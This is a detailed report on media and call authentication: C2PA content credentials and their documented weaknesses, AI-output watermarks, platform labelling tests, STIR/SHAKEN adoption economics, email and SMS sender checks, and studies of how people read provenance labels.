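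As with attestation levels on phone calls, a valid signature doesn't show that the signer's assertions were accurate. It also can't reveal edits that nobody recorded, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* points out. Golaszewski and colleagues complain that promotional material and public statements by C2PA's advocates have sometimes overstated what the technology does.

### Assurance levels and the conformance programme

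How far a manifest can be trusted depends largely on how hard it is to make the signing product sign something false. Since 2025 C2PA has run a conformance programme that approves and lists signing products, validators and certification authorities. It also gives each signing product an assurance level, currently up to Level 2, for how well it protects its key and the software that writes the manifest. From version 2.3 of the standard, a signer's certificate can reflect the product's security, so a platform could treat a picture from a well-protected phone differently from one signed on a laptop. When Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026, C2PA had no guidance on how to show the public this difference.

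The same software can be much safer in a data centre than on a personal computer. The administrators who control a data centre's signing service want it to work properly, but the owner of a personal computer may be the forger, and can replace the program that writes the assertions. Many computers have a chip that prevents anyone from copying the signing key, but it does little to stop an unauthorised program from using the key. Young and colleagues considered the problem "relatively tractable" on phones, because Android and iOS can detect whether the owner has removed the system's built-in restrictions.

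Google's Pixel Camera app reached Level 2, which at the time was possible for a mobile app only on Android. In August 2026, however, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presented an AI-generated picture that a public validator accepted as an unedited photo from that app. Buchanan had taken full control of the phone, which defeats the checks that Young and colleagues relied on. A YouTube video made for the same demonstration carried a notice that it had been captured with a camera. Some of the underlying flaws are in the hardware, so Google can't simply fix them in phones it has already sold.

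Buchanan concludes that C2PA on Android is broken and that nobody can realistically patch it. A Pixel signature is probably still evidence that a picture is genuine, because most people who post holiday pictures won't attack their own phones. It is much weaker evidence when someone has a strong motive to deceive, as with a picture submitted to support a large insurance claim.

Golaszewski and colleagues found that the conformance programme approves products based largely on what their makers report, without examining the source code or how the products work. It also sets no security requirements for validators. An approved product may therefore break C2PA's own rules.

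### The Nikon camera and the flying pug

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let owners of its Z6III camera load a certificate and sign their photos. Within about a week, photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could make it sign a picture it hadn't taken. He later got his camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* notes that he didn't have to break the cryptography.

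Nikon confirmed the flaw on 4 September, suspended the service, and told owners it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. The suspension stopped new cameras from getting certificates. But as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains, a camera that already had one could keep signing as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's online service. Nikon therefore needed validators to reject the certificates it had revoked, but they didn't check for revocation by default. When Horshack forced a check, his pictures correctly failed validation.

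Golaszewski and colleagues tested the pug picture. Adobe's validator still reported its signature as valid, another approved validator reported it as invalid, and neither reported that Nikon had revoked the certificate. They write in their summary, dated 23 April 2026, that Nikon revoked it in November 2025 and that Adobe's validator accepted the picture "over six months later", but those dates are less than six months apart. PetaPixel's account fits better. It reported on 22 September 2025 that Nikon had emailed owners late the previous week and that forced checks were already failing, so Adobe's validator probably accepted the picture about seven months after the revocation.

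C2PA made revocation checks optional out of concern for privacy. If a reporter's validator checks a certificate with the authority that issued it, the authority learns that someone is examining a file signed with that certificate. This is a reasonable worry. *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* (McCollum, 2026) describes evidence from Golaszewski's team that validation already leaks a good deal of information. Websites that check uploaded files receive the whole file, the user's internet address and the time of the check. Even a validator that runs on the user's own device may contact a server every minute while it is open.

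However, C2PA's rules allow only the kind of check that raises this worry and forbid published lists of revoked certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that such lists protect privacy much better, since a validator can download the whole list without revealing which certificate it is checking. They want C2PA to require revocation checks that preserve privacy. While checks remain optional, revoking a certificate may not change what a reader sees.

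### Places and times that the signature doesn't protect

C2PA lets a signer exclude parts of a file from the digest. This means a photographer can, for example, delete the location of a witness's house before publishing a picture, without breaking the signature on the rest. But someone could also replace the excluded bytes without breaking the signature.

Google's Pixel 10 Pro excluded the location data from the digest. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a photo from one of these phones, and an approved validator displayed the false location without detecting the change. The picture was unaltered, but a false location can still mislead people in a dispute about which town a missile hit. The researchers propose letting people remove private details through an additional signature instead of leaving those details unprotected.

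The timestamp has a similar weakness. The timestamp authority signs a digest of the manifest's signature, but nothing in the signed data refers back to the timestamp. Someone can therefore replace the timestamp, and validators will show the new date without warning that it may not be the original. An honest authority confirms only the current time, so a replacement should normally make a picture look newer than it is. A later date could still help a commander dismiss a real video by making it appear to have been made after the dispute began. The video's maker could produce a copy with the earlier timestamp, but a court would then have two valid timestamps to choose between.

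Excluded bytes can also make a picture look older. In *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (2026), Buchanan used them to make an image of the winning EuroMillions numbers that appeared to date from hours before the draw on 28 August. Buchanan admits the image is an obvious edit, but a public validator accepted the time. The timestamp authority had correctly confirmed when it received the digest, but the digest didn't cover the excluded bytes.

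### Honest files that fail

The Arizona Secretary of State, whose office oversees the state's elections, ran a pilot to sign official media with C2PA. One image from the pilot validated in January 2025 but failed a year later in two widely used validators, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues attributed such failures partly to expired certificates and found that some signed files become unverifiable within months. American law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months and broadcasters to keep records of political advertisements for two years.

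A timestamp is supposed to help by letting a validator check whether the certificate was valid when the signer used it, but the Arizona image shows that a file can still fail validation. If an official signs a genuine notice about polling places, voters' software may later report a problem with it, which could discredit the notice without any action by a forger.

Validators can also disagree about the same picture, so each side in a dispute could cite the one that supports it. In tests by Golaszewski and colleagues, approved validators sometimes gave contradictory answers about whether a picture was valid, and users could get conflicting answers about whether AI had made it. One cause is that a claim doesn't record which version of the standard its signer followed. Validators also disagree because the rules let them ignore malformed fields and don't make clear which manifest in a file is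 the active one, as Golaszewski and colleagues explained in a February 2026 talk.

### How serious the weaknesses are

The security analysis judged C2PA against five goals. C2PA claims only the first two, but the researchers argue that any such system also needs the other three.

| Goal | Claimed by C2PA? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity: validators can detect changes to the manifest | Yes | Validators may accept compromised keys |
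| Weak file integrity: validators can detect changes outside the excluded bytes | Yes | Validators may accept compromised keys |
| Timestamp agreement: the signer and the validator have the same time | No | Attackers can replace timestamps |
| Validator consistency: approved validators agree about a file | No | Vague rules and weak certification |
| Strong file integrity: validators can detect any change to the file | No | Signers may exclude bytes |

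The researchers conclude that C2PA fails all five goals. Their formal analysis, which used mathematical models of the protocol, did find that signers and validators reliably agree on the assertions, and in the February talk they said that C2PA achieves its limited goal of making changes to the assertions evident. They judge the first two goals more harshly because of what can happen after someone steals or misuses a key. This is a realistic concern, since it took photographers about a week to misuse Nikon's key.

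C2PA doesn't appear to have replied publicly. It could fairly answer that it never promised the other three goals and that it allowed exclusions on purpose. But newsrooms and courts usually want to know when and where someone took a picture, so a system that protects only the image leaves out much of what they need. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

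Horshack had independently reported the revocation problem and asked the makers of one widely used validator to check for revocation by default. Version 2.3 of the standard, released in January 2026, and Google's Pixel 10 Pro incorporated some of the researchers' suggestions. Version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

Most of the weaknesses they found are in C2PA's rules, so the coalition could fix them by requiring revocation checks, tying the timestamp to the signed data and testing products before approving them. New rules wouldn't prevent Buchanan's attack on the phone. With these changes, forging a photo's history would probably require attacking a device or stealing a key, and a stolen key would stop working once someone reported it.

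### Watermarks

An encoder hides a watermark in a picture or recording by making tiny changes to the pixels or sound, and a matching decoder reads a short message from those changes, often just an identification number. A watermark can hold far less information than a manifest, but it can survive when a platform strips the data attached to a file. Companies mostly use watermarks to mark AI output. Nikon and the news agency Agence France-Presse have also been developing one for real photographs, according to heise online.

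Ordinary edits may weaken a watermark only slightly. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, used Meta's Pixel Seal to add a 256-bit watermark to 500 AI-generated images. They counted the watermark as present if the decoder recovered more than 192 bits (75%). An image without a watermark should match about 128 bits by chance, with a standard deviation of 8 if each bit behaves like a coin toss, so a false alarm would need a result more than eight standard deviations above the average.

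They then edited the images and measured how many bits survived in the worst case.

| Edit | Lowest share of bits recovered from any image |
|---|---|
| None | 97.3% |
| Moderate JPEG compression | 97.3% |
| Cropping by 10% and resizing | 90.2% |
| Simulated screenshot, with shrinking and compression | 90.6% |

Every image stayed well above the threshold. But Pixel Seal is among the most robust tools available, and nobody in this experiment tried to remove the watermark. Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers removed watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of image or sound quality. Nemecek and colleagues cite a proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible watermarks from images. Attackers can also add a watermark where it doesn't belong, making a real photograph appear to come from an AI tool.

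As with AI detectors, unlimited access to the decoder makes these attacks easier. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before a company opens its decoder to the public.

### When the manifest and the watermark contradict each other

A manifest and a watermark on the same image can contradict each other even when each passes its own check. Nemecek and colleagues signed each of their 500 watermarked images twice, once with a manifest disclosing that an AI system had made the image and once with a manifest that described a person editing it and did not mention AI. Both manifests were valid because C2PA's rules allow this omission.

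The researchers submitted one of the images to a public validator, which reported AI generation when the image carried the first manifest and human editing when it carried the second. The validator didn't check for the watermark. It warned that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made the certificate themselves. A certificate from an approved authority would remove this warning, but the two reports would still contradict each other.

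This can happen without intent to deceive. A designer might generate a picture, touch it up in a program that supports C2PA, and export it with a manifest that records only the edits. The standard doesn't require the editing program to check for a watermark first.

Nemecek and colleagues propose checking both the watermark and the manifest, and flagging any image whose watermark indicates AI but whose valid manifest doesn't. This correctly sorted all 3,500 of their test images, including 2,000 with the contradiction. The test was easier than real use, because the researchers had applied the watermarks themselves and knew which decoder to use. A real validator would need access to many companies' decoders. The method also misses images whose watermark a forger removed before signing, because nothing then contradicts the manifest.

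### Reversal attacks and Microsoft's remedy

In a reversal attack, someone makes a trivial AI edit to a real photograph so that it looks AI-made. The manifest can expose this by recording what changed, but the AI tool's watermark shows little more than that AI was involved.

An attacker would therefore like to remove the manifest and leave the watermark. To counter this, Young and colleagues propose that the company that signs a picture keep a copy of the manifest online, and that the watermark contain the number needed to find it. They also considered fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a picture's general appearance. Similar pictures get similar codes, so an investigator can use a fingerprint to search for an earlier version, but different pictures sometimes match too.

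They listed 60 combinations of results that a validator might get from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint after various attacks and errors. In 20 of these, the validator could be highly confident that the file was the one the signer had signed, with its history unchanged. There were two ways to get there:

- The file contains a valid manifest, and the digest matches.
- The watermark leads to a stored manifest, and the digest in that manifest matches the file.

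Some of the 60 combinations are much more common than others, so 20 out of 60 is not a success rate. The second route works only if somebody removes the manifest without changing the picture data. If a platform recompresses the picture, the digest no longer matches, even though the picture looks the same and the watermark still leads to the right manifest. Young and colleagues treat that result as low confidence, and suggest that public validators show only high-confidence results and that investigators get access to the rest. This would prevent many misleading labels, but viewers would also see no history for many honest pictures.

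The scheme doesn't resolve the contradictions that Nemecek and colleagues found. If the manifest is valid and the digest matches, the validator accepts the file without checking the watermark. It would therefore accept their AI images with the misleading manifest if the signer was on its trust list. Also checking the watermark would catch these images, but it would add a step for every file.

A reversal attack can also work the other way, by attaching a stolen camera certificate to an AI image. Young and colleagues expect a good validator to reject the image if someone has reported the theft and the trust list is up to date. Nikon's experience suggests that these conditions may not hold.

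The scheme gives the most confidence when a trusted company generates and signs a picture in its own data centre, so it currently works best for AI-generated pictures. Young and colleagues say that high confidence isn't feasible for pictures signed by a conventional offline camera. They want camera and phone makers to sign inside a secure enclave, a part of the hardware that the device's owner can't tamper with. Some expensive news cameras may already have one, but cheap cameras generally don't. A witness filming an attack in a town without internet access is likely to have some of the weakest protection, unless manufacturers put this hardware into ordinary devices.

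## Who adopts authentication, and why

Secure hardware makes a camera more expensive, and its owner gains little if nobody checks the signatures. Phone companies and social media platforms also pay for authentication themselves, while the benefit depends largely on what other companies do.

### Why adoption can stay low

A simple model treats signing as an investment. A sender signs when

v × g > k

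where v is the share of recipients who check signatures, g is what the sender would gain if every recipient recognised its messages as genuine, and k is the cost of signing.

Suppose a business would gain $10,000 a year if all its customers could recognise its calls, and signing them costs $2,000 a year. If 5% of recipients check, signing brings in only $500. Signing pays only when more than 20% of recipients check ($2,000 ÷ $10,000).

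Recipients make a similar calculation, because checking is hardly worth the trouble if few messages are signed. If v starts at 5%, this business and others like it don't sign, so recipients have no reason to start checking. If v starts at 60%, signing brings in $6,000, so the businesses sign and recipients keep checking. Either situation can last for years, even if nearly everyone would be better off in the second.

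Real senders differ in how much they would gain. At the same cost, a bank that would gain $200,000 should sign once v passes 1%, while a plumber who would gain $2,500 should wait until it reaches 80%. The bank's signatures may persuade more recipients to check, which may lead another business to sign. But if v reaches only 3% after the banks sign, and the next sender needs 10%, adoption stops there.

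The model simplifies one that Ozment and Schechter (2006) used in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* to study how to speed up the spread of secure internet protocols. In their version, the benefit to each user grows with the share of users who have adopted the technology, quickly at first and then more slowly. They also noticed that recipients get the full benefit of authentication only if they refuse unsigned messages, which means losing contact with every honest sender who hasn't adopted it yet. Recipients will therefore hold back until the benefit outweighs that loss.

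Ozment and Schechter describe several ways to get past the threshold. In the example above, a fine of more than $2,000 for not signing would make signing worthwhile even if nobody checked. A government could require just enough users to sign to reach the threshold and leave the rest to follow. A subsidy that cut the cost to $500 would lower the threshold to 5%. Developers can bundle the technology with something useful in itself, or start inside one large organisation, as happened with fax machines, which companies first bought to connect their own offices.

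A mandate also forces some users to spend more than they gain. The two researchers warn that these users will resist unless someone else covers their costs.

### The American mandate for phone companies

In the TRACED Act of 2019, Congress required phone companies to sign calls on their internet-protocol networks, but let the FCC give more time to companies that would suffer undue hardship. The FCC's May 2026 proposal lists the extensions the agency granted. A "small" company here has 100,000 or fewer subscriber lines.

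| Deadline | Who had to sign by then |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2021 | Phone companies without an exemption |
| 30 June 2022 | Small companies that sell service over other companies' equipment |
| 30 June 2023 | Small companies with their own equipment |
| None so far | Companies that can't get the token needed for a certificate, small companies whose calls start by satellite, and any part of a network too old to carry SIP messages |

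The FCC gave small phone companies more time to start signing calls because few vendors offered them suitable products and signing would cost them a lot relative to their revenue, though it expected costs to fall. It later shortened the extension by a year for small companies without their own equipment because it thought they were a likely source of illegal robocalls. The FCC extended the signing requirement to gateway companies in 2022 and to some other companies along the call's route in 2023.

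In 2025, 85% of the traffic between the largest carriers was signed, compared with 17.5% for smaller carriers. TNS attributes the gap to the smaller carriers' slow move from old switched networks to internet-protocol ones, which costs money and needs technical staff they may not have. TNS has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells a service that manages the move, but the explanation fits how signatures get lost.

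In the model, v counts only recipients whom the signature reaches, so a small carrier that buys signing software gets little from it if the next company along the route drops the signature. With the two percentages as v in the earlier example, signing would bring in $8,500 a year among the large carriers and $1,750 among the small ones, and would cost $2,000 in both cases. Small carriers also pay more if they have to replace their switches first.

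The mandate therefore seems to have worked best where signing was already relatively cheap. It didn't cover the most expensive step, since no STIR/SHAKEN deadline applies to the old equipment itself. The large carriers might have signed much of their traffic without the mandate, and these figures can't separate its effect from that of their earlier investment in newer networks.

The FCC has proposed repealing the extension for companies that can't get a token and is considering repealing the one for satellite calls. Neither change would increase coverage much. FCC staff found 338 filings that claimed the token extension, 3.2% of the filings in the Robocall Mitigation Database at the time. Of these, 272 gave a reason that belongs to a different exemption, for companies that don't control the equipment needed to sign. The FCC admits that it has never fully explained that exemption. Only nine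 companies have claimed the satellite extension.

Low coverage also delays one of the main benefits of signing. Unmitigated Risk's *Why hasn’t SHAKEN/STIR made a big dent in the volume of robocalls?* argues that signatures mainly help phone companies build reputations for callers and for one another, which becomes far more practical once nearly everyone signs. Early adopters therefore pay for years before they get much of this benefit.

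### Companies paid by the call

The model assumes that the sender decides whether to sign. On the phone network, the caller's phone company decides, and it may earn money from calls that a careful signer would refuse. Numeracle told the FCC that "originating carriers are compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity", and called this a fundamental conflict of interest. ZipDX complained that some companies with signing tokens accept any customer who pays the bill. The FCC agrees that some companies avoid even basic checks on the providers whose calls they carry because they want the revenue.

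A phone company that earns a tenth of a cent per call would lose $10,000 a month by turning away a customer who makes 10 million calls a month. Nearly all the benefit would go to the people spared those calls, most of whom are other companies' customers. A $1 million penalty, the amount Lingo agreed to pay over the fake Biden calls, would outweigh the income only if the company expected more than a 1% chance each month of having to pay it.

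Fines therefore have to be likely or very large. Removing a company from the Robocall Mitigation Database is a stronger threat, because the company loses its income from honest callers too. But a company with few honest callers has little to lose, especially if its owners can start again under another name.

### Cameras and AI tools sign, but platforms often ignore it

Authenticating media requires the maker of a camera or AI tool to attach a manifest and the platform to keep and show it. Makers have moved faster than platforms. C2PA's hundreds of members include Intel, Sony, Nikon, the Associated Press, Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok, according to The Washington Post. Google's Pixel 10 was the first phone to sign every photo, according to Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026), a guide from an advertising company. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai,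 Gao (2026) reports that OpenAI uses both C2PA manifests and Google's SynthID watermark and has extended this to audio.

In 2025, the Post tested what platforms do with this information by making a video with OpenAI's Sora and uploading it to eight of them. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-made, and viewers had to look hard for the notice.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test in the same year. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools.

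In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The table combines Indicator's results with an analysis by IPTC, which maintains a widely used standard for describing news photos.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled | Whose content it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Google's and OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
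| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's, none of Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | None of Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% of images (15 of 105) | Some of Meta's |

The platforms failed partly because they checked for different things. Although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, its AI tool filled in an ordinary, unsigned description field instead of attaching a C2PA manifest. Instagram apparently read that field but not C2PA manifests, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest checked for both but couldn't interpret the more complex manifests from Google's tools. A score of 67% is about what one would expect from a platform that recognised two of the three companies' marks.

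IPTC recommends that AI tools attach both kinds of information, which should be an easy fix. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that the platforms have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lack only the will. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead C2PA, said many platforms already read the manifests but sometimes use them only internally.

In the model, a platform pays to read, store and display credentials, but most of the benefit goes to photographers and viewers, which may explain this reluctance. Until platforms show credentials, a photographer who buys a signing camera gets no benefit from its signatures on social media, however secure the camera is. The photographer may still benefit when sending pictures directly to a news agency that checks credentials.

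These tests are only indirect evidence about genuine photographs, because both publications posted AI-made content. A platform that ignores manifests on AI images presumably ignores manifests from cameras too, but one that labels AI images may still not show a camera's signature.

The results may also be out of date. According to Billo, YouTube added automatic labels in May 2026, and Meta began using C2PA data in June to detect ads made with other companies' AI tools. Young and colleagues want platforms to go further by displaying validated manifests by default and letting users download the complete record.

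### Legal deadlines in California and the European Union

California's plan covers AI tools, cameras and platforms. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) describes labelling all AI-generated content as fake, labelling a large share of real content as real, and displaying both labels prominently online. The European Union's marking rules apply to AI output, so they do less for people who want to prove a photograph is genuine.

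| Start | Where | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Providers of new generative AI systems | Mark output in a machine-readable form |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes | Label them visibly |
| 2 August 2026 | California | Providers of AI systems with over 1 million monthly users | Embed hidden marks and offer a free checking tool |
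| 30 September 2026 | California | Providers of publicly accessible AI systems of any size | The same, under revised rules |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | Providers of generative AI systems already on the market before August | Mark output in a machine-readable form |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Platforms with over 2 million monthly users | Detect standard provenance data and show it to users |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Sites that offer AI models for download | Don't knowingly offer models that fail to mark their output |
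| 1 January 2028 | California | Makers of cameras and other recording devices | Let users attach a record of origin |

The platform duties matter most for getting past the threshold, because they raise v for everyone who signs. According to a California Legislature analysis, platforms must tell users when provenance data reliably show that AI made or substantially altered content, or that a recording device captured it, and must let users inspect the data. A photographer's signature could then reach viewers on Instagram even if Meta gained nothing by showing it.

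California first had to fix a mismatch between its laws. The committee's analysis quotes the legislator behind SB 1000, the September amendments, who explained that AI companies could mark their output in any format, while platforms had to read only marks that followed widely adopted standards. An AI company could therefore have obeyed the law with a mark that no platform had to read, much as Meta's mark went unnoticed on LinkedIn. SB 1000 now requires AI companies' marks to be compatible with recognised standards. It also removed the companies' duty to offer users a visible label, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

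The rule for download sites, described by Mayer Brown (2025), covers open-weight models, whose users are otherwise hard to regulate. It should make it harder to find models that don't mark their output, but people who have already downloaded one can keep using it, and others may be able to remove the marking.

Penalties differ greatly between California and the EU. Before SB 1000 passed, TechInformed reported that California could fine a company $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately. A violation lasting a full year would cost about $1.8 million, which the largest platforms could easily afford. According to Jarovsky (2026), *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, the EU can fine companies that fail to mark AI output up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore be fined up to €3 billion.

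The size of a fine matters less if nobody imposes it. Gao reports that by March 2026, only eight EU member states had given the European Commission a contact point for enforcement, although the deadline was August 2025. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to comply, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). In California, ten days after companies' duty to offer a checking tool took effect, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of those detectors, though the law may not have covered all thirteen companies at the time.

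### When signing starts to pay for fraudsters

Fraudsters make the same calculation as honest senders, with different numbers. Suppose getting a certificate under false pretences costs a fraudster $2,000. If every recipient trusted the signature, the certificate would bring in an extra $5,000 during the month before somebody revoked it. The fraudster's threshold is then 40%, compared with 20% for the honest business in the earlier example.

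When v is between 20% and 40%, the honest business signs and the fraudster doesn't, so a signature is strong evidence of honesty. Once v passes 40%, both sign, and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1. Wider adoption therefore makes a signature more useful at first but can later make it less so. This may partly explain why many illegal American calls now carry a high attestation level.

Stricter vetting can keep fraudsters out, but it also raises costs for honest senders. If vetting adds $3,000 to everyone's costs, the fraudster can no longer profit, because the certificate costs as much as it could ever bring in. The honest business now spends $5,000 a year and should sign only when v is above 50%, so adoption that was about to grow quickly might stall.

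Fast revocation is less of a burden on honest senders. If the authority cancels the fraudster's certificate after a week instead of a month, the extra income falls to roughly $1,250, which is less than the original $2,000 cost. Somos, which manages American toll-free numbers, made a similar argument to the FCC. It wants thorough vetting before anyone can make calls, but it also expects that being able to revoke privileges immediately would reduce the incentive for fraud. The calculation holds only if somebody notices the fraud within the week and recipients check for revoked certificates, which many C2PA validators don't do by default.

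### Website padlocks

The padlock that web browsers used to display shows how a credential can become nearly universal and stop helping people spot fraud. It meant that the site had a certificate for its domain name and an encrypted connection, a combination called HTTPS. *Inside "MOAR TLS"* (Schechter, 2017) describes Google's campaign to spread HTTPS, which had gained ground only slowly in over 20 years.

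Two changes made HTTPS much more attractive to website owners. In 2015 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, began issuing free certificates through largely automatic software, which cut k to almost nothing for many sites. Google's Chrome browser gradually began to warn users about sites without HTTPS, and since 2018 it has marked all such sites "Not secure". Website owners then had a reason to adopt HTTPS even if their visitors had never heard of certificates.

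Phishing sites could get free certificates just as easily as legitimate sites, since a criminal who registers a domain name resembling a bank's does control that domain. In 2023 Google replaced Chrome's padlock with a neutral settings icon because many people wrongly thought the padlock meant a site was trustworthy.

HTTPS does not separate honest websites from dishonest ones, but it still succeeded because it was worth adopting just to stop outsiders from reading or altering what people send to a site. STIR/SHAKEN has no comparable extra benefit for the person answering the phone, so its value depends more on who can get a certificate.

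### Email and text messages

Large mailbox providers used their control over delivery to make senders authenticate. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to sign their messages, publish a list of the servers allowed to send their mail, and publish a policy for mail that fails the checks. Google applies these rules to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Microsoft introduced similar rules for Outlook.com in 2025. Senders that ignore these rules risk having their mail refused or sent to the spam folder.

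This works because a few companies run a large share of the world's mailboxes and can check every message without asking their users to do anything. For a shop whose customers mostly use Gmail, v jumps to a high level in one step. Mailbox providers also have better incentives than the phone companies that put calls on the network, because they don't charge senders for each message, and spam takes up their storage and annoys their users.

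A spammer can also register a domain and sign for it correctly, so Google tells bulk senders to keep user spam reports below 0.3% of their messages. The signature shows which domain sent the reported messages, and the reports help Google decide how to treat that domain's future mail.

Large American phone companies could try the same approach by refusing unsigned calls. But they would also block honest callers whose calls lost their signatures on an older network, and those callers couldn't fix that themselves.

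Singapore avoided this difficulty with text messages by using a registry instead of signatures. Businesses there often send texts under a name rather than a number. Scammers could once use a bank's name, and their texts would appear in the same conversation as the bank's real ones. Since January 2023, organisations have had to register the names they use, and texts from unregistered names arrive under the label "Likely-SCAM".

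The phone networks check the sender's name for every customer, so v is close to 100% from the start, and a business that doesn't register is penalized on every text it sends. Singapore could do this partly because it has one regulator and only a few mobile networks. But the registry covers only texts that display a name, so a scammer can still text from an ordinary phone number or use a messaging app.

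## What a missing credential shows

A recipient who distrusts unsigned calls or pictures assumes that honest senders sign. Singapore applies much the same reasoning to unregistered sender names. This works only if nearly all honest messages arrive signed.

### The arithmetic of absence

Let c be the share of honest items that arrive with a valid credential, and u the share of fakes that arrive without one. The rule for likelihood ratios then gives:

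odds that an unsigned item is honest = odds before checking × (1 − c) ÷ u

Suppose no forger ever gets a credential, so u = 1. If 2% of honest items arrive signed, the factor is 0.98 and a missing credential barely changes the odds. If 90% do, the factor is 0.10, a large change. But when fakes are rare, most unsigned items are still honest. The table assumes 100,000 items, of which 1,000 are fake.

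| Honest items that arrive signed (c) | Unsigned honest items | Unsigned fakes | Share of unsigned items that are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97,020 | 1,000 | 99% |
| 50% | 49,500 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 90% | 9,900 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 99% | 990 | 1,000 | 50% |

A platform that blocked everything unsigned at c = 90% would stop all 1,000 fakes but also 9,900 honest items. That is worthwhile only if a fake does at least about ten times as much harm as blocking an honest item. Blocking everything unsigned would be a bad rule for news footage, but a company might reasonably hold every unsigned request to change a supplier's bank details, since one phone call can correct a mistake and fakes are probably more common among such requests.

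Warnings do less harm than blocking, but a "suspicious" label on every unsigned item would still be wrong about nine times in ten. At c = 2%, the label would appear on 98% of all items, and people would soon stop reading it.

The inference gets weaker still when forgers obtain credentials. If half of the fakes arrive signed, the factor at c = 90% doubles to 0.20. If u falls below 1 − c, a missing credential becomes evidence of legitimacy. American phone calls may be near that point. TransNexus's figures for August 2026 imply that robocalls made up between 2.3% and 4.1% of unsigned calls, compared with 3.2% of all calls. The range is wide because the figures don't give separate counts for signed calls with a B and those with a C. A missing signature therefore multiplied the odds that a call was not a robocall by between 0.8 and 1.4.

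Darapaneni and colleagues call a C2PA manifest evidence when present and "silent when absent". This is roughly right for a random picture on the web today, but too lenient when the claimed sender is known to sign everything. The relevant c is the claimed sender's. If a news agency signs all its pictures and 99.9% reach a newspaper with their signatures intact, the factor for an unsigned picture attributed to the agency is 0.001. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) recommends starting with material whose authenticity matters most, such as official announcements, election information and payment approvals, and accepting that the rest of the internet will stay noisy. Those senders could also announce that they sign everything, much as email domains publish a policy for mail that fails the checks.

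### How people read labels and their absence

Credentials on genuine pictures can raise trust in the news outlet that shows them. For *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues showed previews of news articles to 6,114 adults in the United States, Britain and Norway in late 2024. Some pictures had no label. Others had a Content Credentials logo alone, the logo with details such as the source, date and place, or a full panel that also described checks and edits. Trust in the outlet averaged 3.9 on a seven-point scale without a label. The logo alone added 0.13, the logo with details 0.29 and the full panel 0.50.

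All the pictures were real, and the researchers made up some of the details they couldn't find. The experiment therefore measured how people respond to a label, not whether it helps them spot a fake. A dishonest outlet with a valid certificate might benefit just as much.

Labels can also lower trust in honest pictures. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), an experiment with 595 British and American participants, found that provenance information often reduced trust. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, some labels reported an incomplete history, as might happen when an editor uses software that doesn't support the standard. According to the same summary, provenance information could make people underrate the accuracy of honest media.

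The one test available for voices is small. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 Americans marked the synthetic parts of 20 recordings. Half the time, at random, a recording came with the words "This originates from a verified source". Listeners spent about 32 seconds less on those recordings, but the label had no reliable effect on their accuracy. They marked only 8% of the fully synthetic speech. They knew they were looking for fakes, so the result is weak evidence about someone who answers the phone off guard.

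Most experiments on missing labels test "AI-generated" labels, whose absence makes a picture look more genuine. A missing camera signature has the opposite effect, so when a platform shows both kinds of label, viewers have to guess what an unlabelled picture means.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested AI labels on 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. Each person judged 24 posts that paired an AI-generated or human-made picture with a true or false claim. One group saw no labels, one saw every AI picture labelled, and one saw some labels on the wrong pictures. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI pictures 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But people in the groups with labels were more likely than those in the group without them to believe false claims with human-made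 pictures, and less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They seem to have treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true.

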